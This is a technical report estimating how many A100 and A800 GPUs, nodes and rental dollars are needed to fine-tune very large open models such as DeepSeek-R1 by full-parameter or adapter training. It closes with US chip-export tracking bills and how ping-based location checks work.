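Developers have trained all the weights of models with more than 400 billion parameters on A100s, though this was pre-training, and the models were dense. In 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 80 GB A100s connected by HDR InfiniBand. One copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. In tests on 280 to 420 eight-GPU servers, each A100 ran at 113 to 126 TFLOPS, or 36 to 40% of its peak. Narayanan and colleagues ran training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak.

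These runs show that A100s and their usual network can handle the memory and traffic of very large models. The runs don't test expert parallelism, which demands more of the network, or the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's small experts. Skywork-MoE used experts on A800s, but it has only 146 billion parameters.

None of the post-trained releases described here documents a full-parameter run on A100s or A800s. ScienceOne used H100s to fine-tune R1, and DeepSeek used H800s for R1's RL. The case for A100s at this scale therefore combines evidence from different runs with calculation. The lack of a direct example is weak evidence against A100s, since Perplexity and Microsoft don't name their GPUs and companies that publish detailed reports usually have newer hardware.

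## When adapters do the same job on fewer GPUs

SFT of DeepSeek-R1 with an adapter fits on three eight-GPU servers, while ScienceOne's smallest full-parameter run used 16 servers. In most tests, adapters match full-parameter training in RL and in SFT on modest datasets. They do worse when the training data contain more information than the adapter can store, as in continued pre-training on many billions of tokens.

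### Memory for an adapter

A frozen BF16 weight takes 2 bytes because it needs no gradient or optimizer state, while a trainable one takes 16. A rank-1 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix in R1 has about 418 million parameters, nearly all of them in the experts. The number grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter has 6.7 billion, or 1% of the model.

| | Full-parameter | Rank-16 adapter, BF16 model | Rank-16 adapter, 4-bit model |
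|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 1.34 TB | 0.38 TB |
| Trainable weights | 1.34 TB | 0.01 TB | 0.01 TB |
| Gradients and optimizer state | 9.4 TB | 0.09 TB | 0.09 TB |
| Total | 10.7 TB | 1.45 TB | 0.48 TB |
| A100s of 80 GB, at least | 135 | 19 | 7 |

These are the author's calculations. They leave out activations, and the last column assumes 4.5 bits per weight, including scaling factors.

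An adapter saves little activation memory, because the backward pass still runs through the frozen layers and computing the gradient of the thin matrix A requires the same stored inputs as computing the full matrix's gradient. But the GPUs do less arithmetic, because they skip the two operations per active weight that produce the frozen weight's gradient. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the total at slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic in full-parameter training.

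### Adapter runs on very large models

The table combines figures from HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed*, Cheng's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground*, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*.

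| Model | Training | GPUs | Format of the frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | SFT | 24 H100s | BF16 |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | RL | 64 H800s | not stated |
| Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion | RL | 8 B200s | INT4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion | RL | 8 B200s | FP4 and FP8 |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | SFT and RL | 8 B200s, plus 8 for rollout in RL | NVFP4 for the routed experts, BF16 for the rest |
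| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | RL | 64 GB300s | BF16 in training, MXFP4 in rollout |

The R1 run is the easiest to move to A100s, because it used BF16 and GPUs with 80 GB. HPC-AI trained a rank-8 adapter with its Colossal-AI software and says this cut the minimum hardware nearly tenfold. The training texts had at most 256 tokens. If each GPU held the complete attention weights for a third of the layers and an eighth of their experts, the weights took about 65 GB and the adapter with its optimizer state 2 to 3 GB. That leaves about 12 GB for activations, so longer texts would require full recomputation, some offloading or a fourth server. At the A100 speeds assumed earlier, with a third less arithmetic, 24 A100s would need 1.6 to 2.7 hours for 40,000 examples of 2,000 tokens (author's calculation).

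Adapter training can use even fewer than three servers. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes training an adapter for DeepSeek-V3 with 70 GB of GPU memory in total. The experts stay in 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory and run on the CPU. Training ran at only 40 tokens per second, and at that speed the same 40,000 examples would take 23 days (author's calculation). On a small set of medical multiple-choice questions, the adapter raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 79%.

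For RL, Mind Lab trained an adapter on Kimi K2 in December 2025. According to Cheng, it came close to the results of full-parameter training with about 10% of the GPU resources. That percentage depends on the baseline. Jiang, who works at Mind Lab, gives 288 A100s as the minimum for full-parameter RL on the same family of models, and the company's 64 GPUs, which have the same memory per GPU, are 22% of that. Scaled down to R1, Mind Lab's cluster would be 48 GPUs in six nodes, a quarter of the 192 estimated earlier for full-parameter RL (author's calculation).

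An adapter also simplifies the RL loop. If the recipe has a drift penalty, the software can switch the adapter off to get the reference model instead of keeping a separate copy of it. After each training step, the software can send only the adapter to the inference engine. In Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), this made the transfer 18 times as fast for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.9 times as fast for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. Keeping the adapter separate also avoids rounding the update into BF16 weights.

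A small A100 cluster can run RL on R1 with an adapter, but the adapter doesn't speed up generation, because the engine still has to read the frozen weights for every token. On 48 A100s, a step of verl's benchmark would take about 75 minutes, nearly all of it rollout, and 200 steps would take about ten days (author's estimate).

### Which runs need 4-bit arithmetic

A100s can't compute in 4-bit floating-point formats (FP4, NVFP4 and MXFP4), but they can store weights in these formats and convert them to BF16 for the calculation. Whether a 4-bit run needs newer GPUs depends mostly on the software.

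Orbit, an open-source RL framework from SphereLab, freezes the model in the same low-precision format for training and rollout, and trains a BF16 adapter. Because both phases use the same rounded weights, rounding causes no mismatch between them. xyzlabs reports rising rewards and test scores over about 200 steps on Kimi K2.6. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system ran stably on a single server, but scores did not improve much. The K2.6 run should be easier to adapt to A100s, which already have kernels for converting INT4 weights to 16 bits. The set-up's eight B200s have as much memory as 18 A100s, so an A100 owner would need three servers to match it (author's calculation).

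Patronus AI ran GLM-5.2's forward pass in NVFP4 arithmetic, which A100s don't support. The weights at first took up 110 GB per GPU, twice as much as expected, because NVIDIA's library stored two copies. NVFP4 gives each group of 16 weights a shared scaling factor, and the forward and backward passes need the weights grouped in different directions. Patronus AI kept one copy and converted it to BF16 in the backward pass, which reduced the weights to 56 GB per GPU. An A100 would have to convert the weights to BF16 in the forward pass as well, but eight A100s could hold the NVFP4 weights with 24 GB to spare on each (author's calculation).

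The evidence that 4-bit weights don't harm learning is thinner. Patronus AI compared NVFP4 with BF16 only on a version of the model cut down to five layers, where the results were nearly the same in both SFT and RL. The full-size model learned to play about 77% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

Kimi K3 needs a large cluster even with an adapter. One adapter run used the Miles framework on 16 servers with four GB300 GPUs each. In 12 hours, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 13 to 23 of 30 problems (43.3% to 76.7%). The training software computed in BF16 and took up about 155 GiB of each GPU's 277 GiB at the start. An A100 cluster with the same total memory would need 30 nodes (author's calculation).

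### Tests of quality

Thinking Machines compared full-parameter training with adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The company tried a range of learning rates for each setting and kept the best. Adapters worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full-parameter training, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would put one at a disadvantage.

In SFT, loss fell along almost the same curve with high-rank adapters as with full-parameter training. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. The AI company Baseten (2025) found the same pattern in a test on writing clinical notes, where ranks 1 and 4 began to lag at 30,000 examples but ranks 8 and above did not. *SRPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA lagged by 13% in large-scale SFT.

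At any rank, large batches can hurt adapters more than full-parameter training, and adapters can do worse if the developer applies them only to the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters trailed adapters on the feed-forward matrices even with the same number of parameters. For R1, this means the experts need adapters too.

In RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full-parameter training. The models had about 8 billion parameters. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, partly confirm this. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems:

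| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adapter, ranks 1 to 32 | 76–79% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 73% |
| Adapter, rank 128 | 5% |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 2% |
| Full-parameter | 77% |

The collapse at high rank probably depends on the settings. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank, whereas Thinking Machines tuned it and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Changing the random seed moved the full-parameter score by several points, so small differences in the table mean little. On logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full-parameter training scored 19.1%. Each method was run only once, but this is the clearest published case of an adapter scoring below full-parameter training in RL.

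### How much information RL provides

Thinking Machines explains the RL results by how little information training provides. GRPO and similar methods multiply each answer's gradient by its advantage. The model wrote the answer itself, so only the advantage contains anything new about what the scorer rewards:

new information per answer ≤ H(advantage)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the value. It is at most about one bit if answers are graded only as right or wrong. SFT provides roughly one bit per token, so an example of several thousand tokens provides several thousand bits.

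These amounts can be compared with an adapter's capacity. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, while full-parameter training stored 3.95. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for R1 can hold about 13 billion bits.

| Training of R1 | Information, at most | Share of a rank-16 adapter's capacity |
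|---|---|---|
| RL like R1-Zero's, 5.3 million answers | 5.3 million bits | 0.04% |
| SFT, 40,000 examples | 80 million bits | 0.6% |
| SFT, 460,000 examples | 920 million bits | 7% |
| Continued pre-training, 10 billion tokens | 10 billion bits | 75% |
| Continued pre-training, 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion bits | 75 times the capacity |

Except for the number of answers, these figures are the author's calculations, based on 2,000 tokens per SFT example. They overstate what the adapter must store, because a model can learn from text without memorizing it. But learning slows before an adapter is full, and the capacity figure comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

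In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

The one-bit limit has exceptions. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems with SFT and with GRPO. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to those examples with SFT and about 57 with GRPO. It could store some with GRPO because the model often wrote the correct answer itself, and rewarding an answer reinforces all of it. Tan and colleagues also planted random codes among the training answers. The model learned most of the codes with SFT but none with GRPO, because it almost never guessed one. RL with an adapter is therefore a poor way to teach facts, but full-parameter RL would have the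 same problem.

A more serious objection is that an adapter with enough capacity may still learn poorly. In Kazakov and Javat's test, a rank-128 adapter failed even though it can store more than a rank-8 one. On harder mathematics, Morris and colleagues report that a model specialized in mathematics averaged 55.0% with about 100,000 trained parameters and 59.5% with full-parameter training. Their adapters were far smaller than ordinary LoRA adapters, so the gap may close at normal ranks.

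The argument is also untested for broad RL on the largest models. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero, but has not run the experiment. Mind Lab found that a single adapter could not improve all of a model's abilities. For its Macaron-V1, it trained four adapters of about a billion parameters each on a frozen GLM-5.2. Cheng does not compare this with full-parameter training, which might have had the same difficulty.

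### Training only some of the weights

An owner with more than three servers but fewer than 16 can train part of the model in full:

| Weights that may change | Trainable parameters | Memory before activations | A100s of 80 GB, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 11 billion | 1.50 TB | 19 |
| Eight routed experts in each MoE layer | 20 billion | 1.63 TB | 21 |
| The last ten layers | 115 billion | 2.95 TB | 37 |

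The author calculated these figures assuming 16 bytes of memory per trainable parameter and 2 per frozen one. Training only the last layers also saves time, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trainable layer.

Attention is probably the wrong place for adapters. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size, and more than four times as much in a larger model. Training only the experts that a subject uses most is more promising for narrow tasks, but the other experts then can't adapt to the changes.

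A common method treats the layers with the largest gradients as the most important and gives them more trainable weights. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested this with adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In RL, the method lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 4.5 percentage points compared with giving every layer the same rank. Putting adapters on all layers is safer unless tests on the actual task show that certain layers matter more.

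Another option is to train an adapter, merge it into the weights and start a new one. The combined change can have a higher rank than either adapter, and memory needs stay the same. Jiang notes that merging loses precision unless it uses a higher-precision copy of the weights.

### When the larger cluster is necessary

Full-parameter training matters most for continued pre-training. Teaching R1 a new language or a large body of technical text may take tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, more than a rank-16 adapter can absorb. Composer 2 is one example of continued pre-training, which its developers found improved the later RL. A higher rank would help, but a rank-256 adapter for R1 has 107 billion parameters, and training it takes 3.1 TB of memory, or 39 A100s, before activations (author's calculation). Very large SFT datasets, such as millions of long reasoning examples, also contain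 more than a low-rank adapter can absorb.

Three to six A100 nodes are probably enough for changes in style, changes to answers on a limited set of topics, or RL on one kind of task. The 40,000 examples used to train R1 1776 and the 460,000 used for MAI-DS-R1 would both fit easily within a rank-16 adapter's capacity. It is less certain that adapters are enough for broad RL across many fields. The information argument favours them there too, but no published test compares them with full-parameter training on a model of R1's size.

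## Which A100 and A800 clusters are large enough

Sixteen nodes with eight 80 GB A100s each are enough to fine-tune every weight of DeepSeek-R1 if the software offloads the optimizer state, and 32 nodes should be enough without offloading. A trillion-parameter model needs roughly 25 to 50 nodes, and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model needs roughly 40 to 80. Several A100 clusters are far larger than 80 nodes. Their owners are more likely to have trouble with 40 GB GPUs, too little host memory, or taking so many nodes away from other work.

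### Nodes needed for each kind of training

The table assumes nodes with eight 80 GB A100 modules, full NVLink, 2 TB of host memory and at least four 200 Gbit/s network cards. "Run" marks a published run or tested recipe on H100s, which also have 80 GB of memory. "Scaled" marks a published set-up scaled in proportion to parameter count or total GPU memory.

| Training | 671 billion (R1) | 1.04 trillion (Kimi K2) | 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
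|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with offloading | 16 (run) | 25 (scaled) | 39 (scaled) |
| SFT without offloading, short texts | 32 (run) | 50 (scaled) | 77 (scaled) |
| RL, answers of about 2,000 tokens | 15 (scaled) | 23 (scaled) | 35 (scaled) |
| RL, answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 16–29 (scaled) | 25–45 (scaled) | 39–69 (scaled) |
| Continued pre-training, 1 trillion tokens in 90 days | 42–70 (calculated) | 50–61 (calculated) | 77–93 (calculated) |

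The author calculated the scaling and the last row. In practice, an owner also has to divide the layers and experts among the GPUs, so they would often use 32 nodes where the table lists 25.

The first row comes from ScienceOne-AI's smallest successful configuration. The team tried nothing smaller, so R1 may fit on fewer than 16 nodes. The second row comes from NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs*, a guide with recipes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. NVIDIA tested both on 32 nodes, so 32 is probably more than R1 needs. Jiang's figure of 256 A100s for training Kimi K2 without offloading also implies lower counts of 21, 32 and 50 nodes for the three models. Neither NVIDIA's guide nor Jiang covers long texts, and ScienceOne-AI ran out of memory on 32 nodes when it used 32,000-token texts without offloading.

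The short-answer RL row is based on verl's smallest set-up, 96 H20s with the whole optimizer offloaded, converted to A100s or A800s with the same total GPU memory. Without offloading, Jiang gives 36 nodes for Kimi K2, which scales to 24 for R1 and 56 for V4-Pro.

For long answers, the low figures come from THUDM's *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100* and the high ones from its *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*. The GLM-5.2 recipe spreads one training copy of the model across all 256 GPUs and splits each text among eight groups of them. During rollout, 64 GPUs process the prompts and 192 generate the answers. Both recipes generate in FP8 and rely on DeepEP, so an A100 owner would have to adapt either one.

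Continued pre-training needs no more memory than SFT, but it can take so long that speed determines the number of nodes. The node counts in this row are based on the A100 speeds assumed earlier, adjusted for each model's active parameters, and are never lower than the count for SFT without offloading. The nodes in the second row would be enough to train on 100 billion tokens in 30 days. NVIDIA's recipe for the full pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 requires 128 H100 nodes, but that is a much longer job.

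The V4-Pro column is the least certain. By Tom's Hardware's chip count, the cluster in *SLAI T-Rex* had at least as much memory as 100 A100 nodes, so its run doesn't show that 39 nodes are enough. The model's sparse attention also has no A100 kernels yet.

### Smaller GPUs, less host memory or a single network card

The next table shows how the count for R1 changes when one feature of the nodes is worse than assumed above.

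| Training of R1 | As above | 64 GB GPUs | 40 GB GPUs | 1 TB of host memory | One network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with offloading | 16 | 20 | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| SFT without offloading | 32 | 40 | 64 | 32 | 39 |
| RL, short answers | 15 | 18 | 29 | 20 | 16 |
| RL, long answers | 16–29 | 20–37 | 32–58 | 27–29 | 16–29 |

These are the author's calculations for eight-GPU nodes. Many supercomputers have four GPUs per node and need twice as many nodes.

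The columns for smaller GPUs keep the total GPU memory constant, which is conservative for SFT with offloading. ScienceOne's 16-node run used only about 30 GB per GPU, so fewer than 32 nodes of 40 GB cards might be enough, provided memory use doesn't briefly peak above 40 GB.

The host-memory figures are based on 25 bytes per parameter for SFT and on the memory use that verl and THUDM report for RL, with a tenth of the memory left free. With better software, 1 TB per node would be enough in every case. For example, Feng and Bertoncini's chunked updates would reduce R1's requirement to about 5.4 TB, or 0.34 TB on each of 16 nodes.

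Having a single network card affects which software the owner needs more than how many nodes. The owner would have to keep each layer's experts inside one node, as verl does, instead of using ScienceOne's method. The 39 nodes in that column have the same total memory as verl's smallest set-up without offloading, which uses 256 H20s. Keeping the experts inside one node is untested for long answers, since both THUDM recipes spread them over at least four nodes.

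### Existing A100 clusters

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's two A100 clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. An and colleagues describe DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2. The other rows give the published specifications of NVIDIA's Selene and three public supercomputers: Perlmutter in California, Leonardo in Italy and JUWELS Booster in Germany.

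| Cluster | Nodes | A100s | Memory per GPU | Network per node | Nodes for SFT of R1 without offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 80 GB | 8 × 200 Gbit/s | 32 (1.6%) |
| RSC-2 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 80 GB | 8 × 200 Gbit/s | 32 (3%) |
| Selene | 560 | 4,480 | 80 GB | 8 × 200 Gbit/s | 32 (6%) |
| Perlmutter, larger part | 1,536 | 6,144 | 40 GB | 4 × 200 Gbit/s | 128 (8%) |
| Perlmutter, smaller part | 256 | 1,024 | 80 GB | 4 × 200 Gbit/s | 64 (25%) |
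| Leonardo | 3,456 | 13,824 | 64 GB | 4 × 100 Gbit/s | 80 (2%) |
| JUWELS Booster | 936 | 3,744 | 40 GB | 4 × 200 Gbit/s | 128 (14%) |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | about 1,250 | 10,000 | 40 GB | 1 × 200 Gbit/s | 77 (6%) |

The last column is the author's calculation. Each of these clusters has enough GPU memory to retrain R1 and larger models. Even V4-Pro would need only about 4% of RSC-1. Perlmutter uses a Slingshot network instead of InfiniBand, so its owner would have to check that the communication software supports Slingshot.

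The table describes the clusters as built. Meta's and DeepSeek's were in use in 2024, but some of these systems may no longer run at full size in late 2026. The oldest date from 2020, and computing centres often replace a system after five or six years.

Offloading is harder on the supercomputers because their nodes have little host memory. A Perlmutter node has 256 GB for four GPUs, while NVIDIA's DGX A100 servers have up to 2 TB for eight. The verl recipe for R1 uses 18 TB of host memory, which is the amount in 70 Perlmutter nodes, still fewer than the 128 needed without offloading (author's calculation).

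Fire-Flyer 2 is the most doubtful of the large clusters despite its 10,000 GPUs. Its A100s are plug-in cards, and NVLink connects them only in pairs. DeepSeek added these links later to train language models. Most expert traffic would therefore use PCIe, and two of the eight GPUs share a PCIe connection. If the GPUs could not compute during these transfers, training would run at about two-thirds of the speed of an A100 cluster with full NVLink (author's estimate). The cards are also slower at arithmetic, reaching 220 TFLOPS in An and colleagues' matrix multiplication test, compared with 263 for the module version.

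The nodes also form two zones of about 600 each with few links between them, so DeepSeek's scheduler allows only one job at a time to span both. A 77-node job fits in one zone. Fire-Flyer 2 could therefore run a short SFT job on R1, but a long run would waste much of the cluster's capacity.

### A800 clusters

Most A800 clusters date from 2023 or later, although the chip was designed earlier. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated as TFLOPS times the number of bits in the format, and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and has 600 GB/s NVLink, so it met both conditions. In November 2022 NVIDIA announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but only 400 GB/s NVLink and so fell outside the restrictions. New rules in October 2023 dropped the link-speed condition, which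 brought the A800 under the controls. NVIDIA therefore had less than a year to sell it freely in China, nearly all of it in 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the Chinese cloud companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered by the end of the year. That would fill 12,500 eight-GPU nodes. The number delivered may differ, and the companies have published little about how they connected the chips.

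Skywork's papers give firmer evidence for individual clusters. The company trained Skywork-13B on 512 A800s in 64 nodes, and Skywork-MoE on 192 nodes with 800 Gbit/s of network bandwidth each. The smaller cluster has enough memory for every R1 job in the first table at the faster assumed training speed, and the larger one also has enough for V4-Pro. *4✖8✖A800服务器部署满血版DeepSeek-R1-671B步骤* describes a much smaller cluster of four eight-GPU servers. These can run R1 in BF16 or train an adapter for it, but they have only a quarter of the GPUs used in ScienceOne's smallest run.

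### Hardware failures during long runs

If one node fails, the whole training job usually stops, because each node holds a part of the model that the others need. Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. For a job on N nodes with a failure rate r per node-day, the average time between failures is 1/(N × r). Their paper also shows how often to save a checkpoint and how much time the job then spends on useful work:

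Δ = √(2w / (N × r))

useful share of time ≈ (1 − N × r × (u + Δ/2)) / (1 + w/Δ)

Here Δ is the time between checkpoints, w the time to write one, and u the time to restart. A longer interval reduces the total time spent writing checkpoints but increases the work lost in each failure, which averages half an interval. The next table assumes 13 minutes to write an 8 TB checkpoint and 20 minutes to restart.

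| Nodes | Time between failures, RSC-1 rate | Time between failures, RSC-2 rate | Best checkpoint interval, RSC-1 rate | Useful share of time, RSC-1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.6 days | 27 days | 10 hours | 96% |
| 32 | 4.8 days | 13 days | 7 hours | 94% |
| 64 | 2.4 days | 6.7 days | 5 hours | 91% |
| 128 | 1.2 days | 3.3 days | 3.5 hours | 87% |

These are the author's calculations, and they assume that a replacement node is ready at once. (The paper also gives 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or 128 nodes. That conflicts with the rates above and with the paper's own projection for larger jobs.)

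An SFT run will probably finish without a failure. If ScienceOne's run took 16 to 27 hours on 32 A100 nodes, the chance of a failure would be 13 to 21%. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning on 64 nodes would take 19 to 37 days by the earlier estimate, with about 8 to 15 interruptions at RSC-1's rate (author's calculation). A team that saves regular checkpoints can manage that many interruptions.

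Failure rates vary widely even within one cluster. RSC-1's monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. A driver bug caused one increase, and faulty InfiniBand links on a few nodes caused another. At the highest rate, a 64-node job would fail about once a day. Poor handling makes failures more disruptive. One 1,024-GPU job on Meta's clusters failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their GPUs 548 times. When Meta trained OPT-175B on about 1,000 A100s, it spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites.

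A cluster needs spare nodes as well as checkpoints. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 448 A100s, where the average GPU node was available 99.5% of the time. If nodes fail independently, all 64 nodes of a 64-node cluster are available only 73% of the time. With two spares, at least 64 are available more than 99% of the time (author's calculation). In the paper's simulation of larger systems, 5 to 20% more nodes were needed than the work itself required.

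Some failures take a long time to detect or repair. On Delta, an error in the GSP, a small control processor on the GPU, took one node out of service for 23 hours. A memory error on another GPU went unnoticed for 17 days because nothing was monitoring for it. *ReviveMoE* also cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month on IBM's clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate is per node, a 32-node cluster would have about one failure a month. Owners of out-of-warranty A100s may have to keep their own spare parts.

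Errors that don't stop the job can do more damage. An and colleagues found calculation and memory errors on Fire-Flyer 2 that the GPUs' error correction missed. These errors caused sudden jumps in gradient size and loss, and some models failed to converge. A team retraining R1 on old GPUs should therefore monitor gradient size and loss and keep several earlier checkpoints.

These measurements end in 2024, so they don't cover A100s as old as most are now. Failure rates may have risen as the chips, cables and power supplies aged. Before a long run, an owner can stress-test every node to check for this and remove the weak ones.

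### Freeing and powering the nodes

A 32-node job (256 GPUs) is routine on Meta's clusters, where jobs at least that large used 66% of the GPU time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. Both clusters were about 84% busy, but a high-priority job can displace others that have run for at least two hours. Jobs can last at most seven days, so a 37-day run would need at least six consecutive jobs. Meta connects its nodes in groups of 20, so a 16-node job can stay within one group, but a 32-node job has to communicate through another layer of switches.

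Owners of smaller clusters would have to commit a larger share of their GPUs. A 256-GPU job would take 57% of Delta's A100s, most of which are in four-GPU nodes. An organization with exactly 32 eight-GPU nodes would have to stop all other work on them. It could do that over a weekend for an SFT run, but RL would take weeks.

Even a large number of GPUs is of little use if they are scattered across small servers. In *vLLM on A100s*, fsaudm describes trying to run DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 18 A100s in nine two-GPU servers. The GPUs had 1,440 GB of memory in total, slightly more than the weights need, but the program ran out of memory. It was set to use only 70% of each GPU's memory, or about 1,000 GB across all 18.

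Electricity is a small part of the cost. An and colleagues measured 4,200 watts for a DGX A100 server during training and 2,500 watts for each of their own nodes. At an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, powering a DGX server costs about five cents per GPU-hour. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning on 64 DGX servers would use 120 to 240 megawatt-hours, or $12,000 to $24,000 of electricity before cooling (author's calculation).

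Power matters more in a data centre with no spare electrical capacity. NVIDIA rates the A100 module at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, but the H100 computes 3.2 times as fast in BF16, so it does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt (author's calculation). An owner who can't get more power therefore has a good reason to replace working A100s.

### Renting A100s

An organization without a cluster can rent one. *A100 GPU Pricing Showdown 2025*, by the rental company Thunder Compute (updated November 2026), lists 80 GB A100s at $1.09 to $2.00 per hour from three smaller providers. The large cloud companies charge more. *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (gpu-cost, 2026), which uses data from June, lists hourly prices of $3.43 at AWS, $3.67 at Microsoft Azure and $5.07 at Google.

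The lowest prices are often for single GPUs. For example, Thunder Compute's figure for the Vast.ai marketplace is a median over separate hosts, which can't form one training cluster. The next table therefore uses Crusoe Cloud's price of $2.00 and Azure's price of $3.67.

| Run on R1 | A100-hours | At $2.00 | At $3.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 40,000 examples, training time only | 57–97 | $110–190 | $210–360 |
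| The same run, with 16 nodes rented for a full day | 3,072 | $6,100 | $11,300 |
| SFT on 100,000 examples of 32,000 tokens | 4,100–6,900 | $8,200–13,800 | $15,000–25,400 |
| Continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens | 7,100–12,100 | $14,200–24,200 | $26,100–44,300 |
| R1's complete RL | 234,000–451,000 | $0.5–0.9 million | $0.9–1.7 million |

These are the author's calculations. The second row is the more realistic price of a small SFT run, because the customer also pays while loading the weights, fixing the software and saving the result. Azure's spot price was $0.82, which would reduce the cost of that day to about $2,500. But Azure can take spot machines back at any time, and losing one node would stop the run.

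For long runs, newer GPUs are usually the better deal. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 rental price in March 2026 at $2.80. An A100 would have to cost no more than $0.88 to match that per unit of BF16 arithmetic, or $1.71 for rollout, where memory bandwidth matters most (author's calculation). A short SFT run is different because the customer is mainly paying for enough memory to hold the model, and both chips have 80 GB.

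Finding enough GPUs at once may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity for all types of GPU was sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had capacity were keeping it. A customer who needs 16 or 32 connected A100 nodes may therefore have to reserve them well ahead or sign a contract that lasts much longer than the run.

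## What the hardware requirement means for chip tracking

Governments that want to control access to advanced AI have concentrated on chips, which they can count and inspect. The main US proposals would track future exports of AI chips, so they would miss the A100s and A800s already in data centres around the world. Clusters of 16 to 32 nodes with these chips are enough to fine-tune all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters. How much this gap matters depends on what the rules are meant to prevent and what else the owner of an older cluster could do.

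### The US proposals in December 2026

Three bills on chip exports were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so details could still change.

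| Measure | Status | What it would do | Effect on installed A100s and A800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | due to join the defence bill | require location checks, audits or similar measures for exported AI chips | mainly when they change hands abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | due to join the defence bill | bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access | none from the sales ban, possibly some from the limits on remote access |
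| MATCH Act | due to join the defence bill | restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | none |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | passed the Senate in May 2026 | reward people who report illegal exports | possibly some, if the chips left illegally |

Only the Chip Security Act deals with tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country such as China. It could be a regular on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or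 a location check by "ping".

In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 0.3 milliseconds means the chip is at most 30 kilometres away (author's calculation). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country.

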